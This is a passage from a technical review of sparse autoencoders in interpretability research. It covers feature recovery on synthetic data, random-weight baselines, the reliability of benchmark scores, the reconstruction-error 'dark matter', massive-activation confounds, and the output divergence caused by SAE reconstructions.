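*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether SAEs can find the features in artificial data designed to suit SAEs. The experimenters drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active per activation, so both numbers matched the data.

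The experiment compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE has nested sets of latents, and each set is trained to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. The experimenters measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent direction. This similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

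| SAE design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some far rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the first case and 71% in the second. When the features were equally common, BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

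In the second case, the SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest. Feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the others. A safety auditor might care most about a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception, and explained variance is a very poor indicator of whether an SAE has it.

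TopK's success may not carry over to language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes this success to the strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, but finds no similar advantage on real activations. The artificial features are also independent of each other, unlike real concepts, which often occur together.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction nearly reversed their ranking by feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but explained relatively little variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most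 variance but matched the features poorly. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions led the matching-pursuit SAEs to explain even more variance while recovering the features less well, because they had learned to exploit the overlap between features.

The best SAE latents also detected features less accurately than simple classifiers trained on the correct labels. On the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, the SAEs reached about 0.88 and the classifiers 0.97.

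The data here consist of directions in activation space by construction, so the SAEs' failures cannot be explained by features that are not directions, as they might be in a language model. The SAEs' size might explain the failures, since they had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately, assuming that language models have more features than any SAE has latents. But the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had exactly the right number of latents, so size cannot explain their failures.

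We can't infer from either experiment what share of a language model's features an SAE finds. That share depends on how many features the model has, how often they are active and how they overlap, and nobody knows these for a real model.

### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of 8 known vectors out of 8,192, the kind of structure that SAEs assume. The experimenters trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these MLPs, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time:

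| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Average cosine with the true output vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The SAE's input was the same vector it had to reproduce. This made its task easier in one respect, but also let it use any directions that happened to reconstruct the vector well. The transcoder also had to determine from the MLP's input which vectors to add, which ruled out many of these alternatives. The transcoder still did better when both methods used the wrong number of active latents. With 4 instead of 8, the average cosines were 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

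Even so, a transcoder with an error of only 1% was far from recovering the true units. Its average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This average counts every neuron equally, while the error depends mainly on neurons that are often active, so a transcoder can get rarely active units badly wrong with little increase in error.

A stand-in's units can be very different from those of the layer it imitates. In another experiment on the same layer, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it, with an error of 7.8%. Each of the MLP's neurons mixed roughly 150 of the original ones. One responded to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

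These results favour transcoders over SAEs for finding an MLP's units, but the test suits transcoders because the MLP has the same form as a TopK transcoder. Ordinary language models don't limit how many neurons can be active at once, and their MLPs may not have a sparse set of true units to find. The model is also tiny, and its neurons mostly track simple things such as word patterns and characters' states.

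### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A latent's decoder sets its direction and its encoder determines when it is active, so a latent can match a feature's direction exactly and still be useless for detecting that feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked both direction and activation in a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions.

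Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, so switching them off had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, the same was true of 2 of the 22. Some of these latents had cosines above 0.999.

One cause is that networks sometimes store two features in opposite directions. Suppose feature A is $(1, 0)$, feature B is $(-1, 0)$, and a latent with direction $(1, 0)$ has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot (1, 0))$. When B is present, the dot product is −1 and the latent stays at 0, although its unsigned cosine with B is 1. An experimenter can still control B by subtracting the latent's direction, so a latent can be useful for steering a feature even if it can't be used to monitor it. The other cause, in the poorly trained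 SAE, is that the matching latent's pre-activation is not among the top $k$, so the SAE sets the latent to 0.

Part of the effect comes from ignoring the sign. But the recovery score in *SynthSAEBench* ignores it too, which is a good reason to also report firing scores such as F1. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Of 83 concepts, only 7 had a closely matching latent, and 1 of those 7 was inactive when its concept was present. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in language models.

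### Random parts that score well

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on real language models by comparing fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stay random. A "frozen decoder" keeps its latent directions fixed at random values. A "frozen encoder" keeps its input weights fixed at random values, so training can adjust only each latent's direction and the threshold at which it becomes active. A "soft-frozen decoder", the constraint mentioned earlier, keeps each direction's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on one layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

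| Version | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best latent identifies something such as a person's profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French. The soft-frozen version also scored well on interpretability, with 0.88 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. This score measures how well a language model can describe the latents and then predict from the descriptions where they will be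 active.

According to the paper's summary, the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, but this compares each score with the best baseline's score on that metric. No single baseline did well on every metric. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

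The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent can learn to align with a feature far better than chance. The paper calculates that latents have practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature, but that doesn't rule out this weaker alignment. The frozen decoder is a stricter control, and its causal-editing score is much lower.

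The experiment shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of learned features unless it is clearly better than the scores of such baselines. With tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given concept by chance. The experimenters did not test transcoders.

### SAEs on a network that has learned nothing

A more drastic control randomises the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions with random weights, including one that kept only the trained token vectors. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

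A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens would activate those latents. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. The two versions often had similar reconstruction scores as well.

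A random network can produce readable latents because language is already sparse. If a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, it can be written as $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to 0. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same few entries of $z$ active. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy data that random MLPs can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more.

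An SAE may describe a random network correctly, because even such a network carries information about the current token. A latent for the word "harbour" is easy to label, but a good label is not evidence that training put the feature there or that the model uses it to compute anything.

Another measure, the variety of tokens that activate a latent most strongly, did separate trained models from random ones. In the later layers of trained models, these tokens varied widely, as one would expect of latents for abstract concepts, whereas most latents in random models responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest this kind of measure as a starting point for better scores. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones.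 They tested only Pythia models, using English-style web text.

### Which benchmark scores track the truth

Data with known features can also be used to check the benchmarks that score SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines six *SAEBench* scores by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking them during training, and comparing some of them with how well SAEs recover the true features in the *SynthSAEBench* data.

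Two scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), failed badly. TPP measures whether switching off the latents most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for others. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender, and measures whether switching off the gender latents corrects it. When the test switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

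For the artificial data, the experimenters also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features with the correct values. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At 500 latents, SCR's rank correlation with true recovery was −0.64. TPP's correlation at its standard setting was about zero.

Concept detection did better, with correlations with recovery of about 0.5 to 0.9 when the test used up to 16 latents to detect features that the SAE was wide enough to learn. But the score reaches its ceiling too early. Almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On real models, a version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable of the six scores. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the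 result by about 0.2%, compared with 23% for TPP with 50 latents switched off.

Reconstruction scores separate similar SAEs more reliably than any of these, but the matching-pursuit SAEs show that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The audit could not compare the interpretability and causal-editing scores with the ground truth, because those scores need real text or a real language model, which the artificial data do not provide.

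On real models, researchers can at least check whether SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similarity of about 0.80 between runs for well-chosen TopK SAEs on language models, and finds that this similarity tracks recovery of the true features on artificial data. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* finds that in short training runs, reconstruction can look finished while the directions in different runs are barely more similar than random ones. Low agreement means at least some of the latents are not the network's own features. High agreement is weaker evidence, because two SAEs can make the same mistake, such as merging two features that usually occur together.

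## What reconstruction error leaves out in language models

Researchers cannot list the features that an SAE has missed in a real language model, but they can study the SAE's dark matter, the often large part of each activation that it fails to reconstruct. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured this part for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. On the study's prompts, SAEs with about 16,000 latents left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 of the 2-billion-parameter model and 53% at layer 22.

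Experiments with wider SAEs suggest that dark matter consists only partly of features that the SAE had no room for. If it consisted entirely of such features, widening the SAE would steadily remove it.

### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted curves to their errors. A plain power law would fall towards zero as the width grows, but a power law plus a constant fitted the data substantially better. Their formula for the normalised error of an SAE with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, is

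$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term does not contain $n$, so it is a floor that extra latents cannot lower. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Active latents | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The floor is an extrapolation from the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained. It can't be a mathematical limit, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything. They expect the formula to hold only when $k$ is small, and they were surprised that it needed a constant at all. One explanation they offer is that the activations contain unstructured noise, and adding latents reduces the error from this noise extremely slowly.

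### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the errors. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and similar SAEs from Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), models that are now more than two years old. From 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, they kept the roughly 247,000 activations after position 200, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these activations and tested the regressions on the rest.

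A regression that predicted the squared length of the error from the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in most cases, but it did worse in the first few and last few layers. The activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss were much poorer predictors.

Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose an SAE lacks two perpendicular features, which have strengths 3 and 1 when present. The squared length of the error is then 9 if only the first is present, 1 if only the second is, and 10 if both are. If $a$ and $b$ are the two strengths, counted as zero when a feature is absent, the linear formula $3a + b$ gives exactly these values. The prediction becomes approximate if the features vary in strength or are not quite perpendicular.

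Another regression predicted the whole error vector and explained between 15% and 72% of its variance. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Engels and colleagues checked that the regression was not just correcting for shrinkage, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short. If it were, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

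An SAE's error can be predictable without being accounted for by its code, because the regression that predicts the error uses the full activation, which the code does not determine. Two activations with the same code can have quite different predictable errors, and closure fails if the next layer responds to the difference.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The regression splits every activation into three parts:

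$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + r(x)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error, $Bx$ is the linear error and $r(x)$, whatever is left, is the nonlinear error. Suppose that two SAEs of different widths give these results:

| Share of the activation's variance | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 30% | 20% |
| Linear error | 15% | 5% |
| Nonlinear error | 15% | 15% |

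In this example, widening the SAE removes only linear error. Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the middle layers of both Gemma models when they held the number of active latents fixed. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, but Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to confirm this.

They then extrapolated the total error to its floor, the level that remains however wide the SAE is, and found that it was higher than the nonlinear error. If the floor in the example were 18%, the wide SAE's 20% error would consist of 2% from absent features that a still wider SAE would learn, 3% linear error that no width removes, and 15% nonlinear error.

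The sources of the linear and nonlinear error are less certain. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. The error would then have three sources: features the SAE has not learned, the dense part, and mistakes the SAE makes about features it has learned. They suggest that the unlearned features and the dense part produce most of the linear error, and that the mistakes produce most of the nonlinear error.

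To test whether the regression could separate these sources, they made artificial activations from an SAE's reconstructions. They removed latents to imitate unlearned features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and added noise to the output to imitate mistakes. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate had a correlation of at most 0.14 with the other kind of noise. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged like an SAE's latents.

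Other experiments tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ. If the nonlinear error were also a sum of missing features, its length should be as predictable as that of the linear error, but across 329 SAEs it was notably less predictable. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error of one Gemma Scope SAE. The new SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained on the nonlinear part and 54% on the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on the nonlinear part. All three differences are in the same direction, but the last two are small. The results fit a difference in the proportion of features better than a clean division into features and non-features. Both parts raise the model's loss, each roughly in proportion to its size.

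Larger SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A small SAE's squared error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicts a larger SAE's error on that token well, although the prediction worsens as the gap in width grows. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. An auditor can therefore use a small SAE to find text where a larger one is likely to do badly. A better average score may also bring little improvement on the tokens with the largest errors.

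Engels and colleagues kept the latents' directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for which latents should be active on each token. This reduced total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. SAEs on the preceding layer's components could predict up to about 10% of the error at layer 20, so other SAEs capture some of what one SAE misses.

### One direction that dominates the score

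The FVU can also make dark matter look much smaller than it is. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take very large values at a few token positions, often including the first. These massive activations depend little on the text, and they cause later attention layers to focus on those positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these activations can put between 70% and 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

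If $w$ is the share of variance along PC1, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888. The SAEs reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. They leave 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained, which contributes only

$$0.00112 \times 0.330 \approx 0.00037$$

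to the total. The SAEs therefore explain 99.96% of the variance while missing a third of everything outside one direction. An SAE that reproduced PC1 perfectly and replaced everything else with its average would still score 99.89%.

The total score can also rank models in the wrong order:

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
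| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Qwen's SAEs have the best total score but the worst score outside the first principal component (PC1). Gemma's have by far the worst total score but do better outside PC1 than Qwen's or Llama's.

Massive activations distort the latents too. Suppose the first principal component (PC1) is the direction $(1, 0)$ and an activation is $(10, 0)$. A single latent pointing along PC1 could reproduce it. So could two latents with directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, each with the value 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Switching off one of the pair leaves $(5, \pm 8.7)$, which has a large second coordinate where the original activation had zero. The latent that was switched off then looks very important, though it represents nothing by itself, and another training run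 can use a different pair.

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they switched each one off. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from another random start. For 50 latents chosen at random, the figure was 19 to 27. An auditor who examined only the most important latents would mostly be looking at ones that depend on the SAE's random start.

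TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't favor the single latent over the pair. The older penalty on the sum of the latents' values causes shrinkage, but it does favor the single latent, because the sum is 10 for the single latent and 20 for the pair. Newer designs lost this benefit. Adding a small penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recur between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in reconstruction outside PC1.

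Delisle and Tan's main repair, called bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. On Qwen, this lowered the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 33.0% to 21.8%, a reduction of about a third. In the other models, the reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9%. In the models whose most important latents had been unusually unstable, the share of the top 50 latents that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

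Most of Qwen's gain comes from the 1.9% of tokens with massive activations. On those tokens, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents to reproduce PC1. Bypass adds one coefficient to the description, but it keeps 99.4% of the gain when it uses only 63 latents, which brings the total back to 64.

An auditor can leave an existing SAE's PC1-aligned latents out of the importance ranking. This makes the ranking about as stable as bypass does, but it does not change the reconstruction.

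How much this matters for published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the activations. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside PC1 is typically 2.1 times the total unexplained share. In Qwen Scope, the ratio is about 99, but it falls to about 1.03 after removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the ratio is at most about 1.05, so PC1 probably had little effect on Engels and colleagues' results.

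Even with the bypass, later layers use PC1 to direct attention, so a description must include the PC1 coefficient along with the latents to achieve closure. The corrected score is still weighted by variance, so it can miss a low-variance direction that matters greatly, such as $v$ in the example where the next layer reads $u + 100v$.

### Features that do not fit on one line

Even with a bypass, SAEs leave much of the variance unexplained. One possible reason is that some features need more than one dimension. For instance, language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, but each SAE latent has a single direction.

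Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can use only one latent for it at a time. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the largest error is $\sin(\pi/N)$, which is 0.38 for 8 latents, 0.20 for 16 and 0.10 for 32. Halving the error takes about twice as many latents on a circle, four times as many on a sphere in three dimensions, and a thousand times as many on a sphere in 11 dimensions.

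An SAE that used two latents at once would need only four, pointing up, down, left and right, to reproduce every point on the circle exactly. But a training loss that penalizes the sum of the latents' values discourages this. To reproduce a point halfway between up and right, the two latents' values add up to 1.41, whereas a single latent pointing at it needs a value of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an SAE with such a penalty can lower its loss by moving away from the feature's true axes and towards many nearly parallel latents. Researchers call this fragmentation "feature splitting".

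One alternative to standard SAEs gives each unit a small subspace instead of a single direction, and limits how many subspaces can be active at once. One unit can then represent a whole circle or sphere. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, this design reduced feature splitting and matched or exceeded standard SAEs with about half as much training data.

Splitting could add to dark matter by using up latents that might otherwise represent rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models how an SAE divides a limited number of latents among features of different dimensions.

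Still, multi-dimensional features do not by themselves explain an error floor, because in the example the error keeps falling, however slowly, as latents are added. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that approximating a curved feature more finely may need more latents, but that curvature alone does not establish that some error must remain. In practice, a slow decline could look like a floor over the widths that researchers have the resources to train. For an 11-dimensional feature, a thousandfold increase in width reduces the squared error only about fourfold.

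*The Geometric Wall* (2026) offers some evidence that the geometry of the data affects reconstruction error. It reports results for SAEs trained on 150 artificial curved surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Dimension governed how quickly error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature how much error remained at the largest width. In Gemma, only six layers had enough SAEs of different widths to estimate an error floor. Geometry ordered those floors as it had on the artificial surfaces, but six layers are too few to rule out that other differences between the layers explain the ordering.

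Features may also be nonlinear, meaning that no flat boundary separates them from others. Suppose a network uses values between 1 and 2 along some direction for one concept and values above 2 for another. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent along that direction is active for everything above its threshold, so it can't respond to the first concept alone. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design makes assumptions about the structure of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions.

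In their experiments, SAEs missed concepts that broke these assumptions, and a new design that allowed for both curved boundaries and differing dimensions found some of them. Dark matter therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as on the network. A missed concept also does not always show up as reconstruction error. In the example with values between 1 and 2, a single latent could reproduce the activation perfectly even though the first concept had no latent of its own.

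### Training on a narrower range of text

Missing features are the most tractable part of dark matter. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

O'Neill and colleagues restricted the training text to one domain rather than making the SAE wider. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at similar sparsity. Their latents were also more specific: one responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to taste sensations, while many of the Gemma Scope latents that were active on medical text responded to words such as "often" or "overall".

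O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error. The medical SAEs left less linear error than the general SAEs, as expected if they had learned features that the general SAEs lacked. But their nonlinear error was higher as a share of the activation's total variance, so the whole improvement came from the linear part. The paper describes the nonlinear error as smaller, which does not match its own measure.

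In terms of closure, training an SAE on medical text shrinks the set of states on which its description has to work. This is reasonable for an auditor who knows where to look. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs trained on general text missed the features behind a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chats found them. Narrow training is less helpful when a model might misbehave in an unexpected setting, because it doesn't push the SAE to learn the features that matter there.

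### Choosing what the compression must keep

What an SAE leaves out matters to its user. Two SAEs with the same number of active latents and the same squared error can lose different information, for instance by getting different coordinates of the activation wrong.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs to preserve linear readouts, meaning weighted sums of an activation's entries that estimate some quantity. Take $n$ activations, and let $y_i$ be the value that the readout should estimate from activation $x_i$. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

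$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w\cdot x_i - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The readout's estimates are then the products $w\cdot x_i$. Fitting a second readout to the reconstructions gives a second set of estimates, and the distortion for this quantity is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets. The training loss adds the average distortion over many such quantities to the usual reconstruction error.

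This changes the cost of leaving a direction out. If $s$ is the sum of squared values along the direction, ordinary reconstruction charges $s$, while the readout term charges $\big(s/(s + n\lambda)\big)^2$. With $n\lambda = 1$:

| $s$ | Reconstruction cost | Readout cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

The largest direction counts 100 times as much as the smallest for reconstruction and only about four times as much for readouts, but the order is the same. Deshpande proves that if every quantity matters equally and the only limit is on the number of dimensions, both losses favour keeping the same directions. To change which directions are kept, the user has to weight some quantities more than others. For example, giving the smallest direction a weight of 5 would raise its readout loss to 1.25, above that of the largest.

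On artificial data, naming a group of quantities in advance reduced the typical distortion for that group by about 25% without worsening reconstruction. Deshpande then compared three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, weighting all quantities equally. Average distortion fell by 10.6–11.4%, and reconstruction error fell very slightly. Among random quantities, 67–69% were clearly better preserved and 9–10% were clearly worse. In a separate test on one Pythia model, the method did not make concepts easier to detect from a few latents.

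Choosing which quantities a reconstruction must preserve is similar to choosing the observables in constrained lumping, but lumping also requires that the observables stay predictable as the system runs. A readout only has to be recoverable from the reconstruction at the same layer. In the three-variable system from *CLUE*, keeping only $x_1$ would preserve a readout of $x_1$ perfectly, but it would not be a lumping because the rate of change of $x_1$ depends on the other two variables.

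The two methods also differ in what uses the reconstructions. Deshpande fits a new readout to them, so rotating every activation in the same way would cause no distortion. A language model's later layers have fixed weights and would not process the rotated activations correctly, so the language-model method still needs the ordinary reconstruction error in its loss.

An auditor could bring the methods closer together by targeting the quantities that the next layer's latents depend on and repeating this at each earlier layer, much as *CLUE* works backwards from its observable. The result would still be approximate, because a linear readout cannot fully capture what a nonlinear layer does with its input.

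## What happens to a language model's output when reconstructions replace its activations

In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether SAE errors favour the directions that later layers respond to most. Much of the disagreement was about what to compare those errors with.

### The dispute over "pathological" errors

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Gurnee also chose a random point at the same distance:

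$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2\; r$$

where $r$ is a random direction of length 1. Judged by reconstruction error, the two replacements are equally good. But the SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer, as measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on attention outputs the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Correcting the length of the reconstructions did not close the gap, so shrinkage was not the cause. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suspected that SAEs make systematic mistakes, which lower reconstruction error might not cure.

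The main experiment replaced the activation of every token in a passage, which could have put the SAE at an unfair disadvantage. If an SAE makes the same error on every token, that error remains at full size when attention averages over tokens, while independent random errors partly cancel. The average of 32 independent random errors is only about 18% as long as each one. As a control, Gurnee replaced only the 32nd token's activation in each of 16,000 passages, so there were no errors on other tokens to combine with. All the divergences fell, but at that token the SAE's reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random error. The same was true at the next token, except when the replacement was at the last layer.

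A random direction is a lenient comparison, however, as Gurnee recognised. For a small error $d$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F\, d$$

where the matrix $F$ records how strongly the output responds to each direction. Suppose the output responds equally to 100 perpendicular directions out of GPT-2 small's 768 and ignores the rest, and that 90% of the activations' variance lies in those 100. A random error puts 100/768, or 13%, of its squared length there. An error spread out like the activations themselves puts 90% there and does about seven times the damage, without any flaw peculiar to SAEs.

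A better comparison would use errors that resemble differences between real activations. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that GPT-2's output changed sooner when they moved activations towards activations from other text than when they moved them towards artificial activations with matching averages and covariances. They also found that real activations sit on plateaus. In one example, rotating an activation in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees.

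Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the first of these results. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x$ to another activation $x_1$ gives

$$x + \alpha(x_1 - x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_1$$

The step adds some of $x_1$ but also removes a fraction $\alpha$ of everything in $x$, and removing what is already in $x$ changes the output more than adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two unrelated activations, which does not involve $x$. With this change, real activations had hardly more effect than artificial ones with the same covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result on directions.

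At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs of different sparsity caused nearly the same divergence as the new baseline of covariance-matched differences. At other layers, the divergence caused by SAE errors was generally closer to this baseline than to the divergence caused by random noise, but the match varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. They also rely on averages, and note that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

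Gurnee's measurement has held up, since Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap with random noise. An auditor who adds noise of the same length as the SAE's error will underestimate how much the reconstruction changes the output. The claim that SAE errors are pathological is much weaker, though the new baseline is also undemanding. It is the difference between two unrelated activations, which is an arbitrary mixture of whatever distinguishes two pieces of text. If an SAE does no better than this baseline, its training has not shifted its errors towards directions that have little effect on the output.

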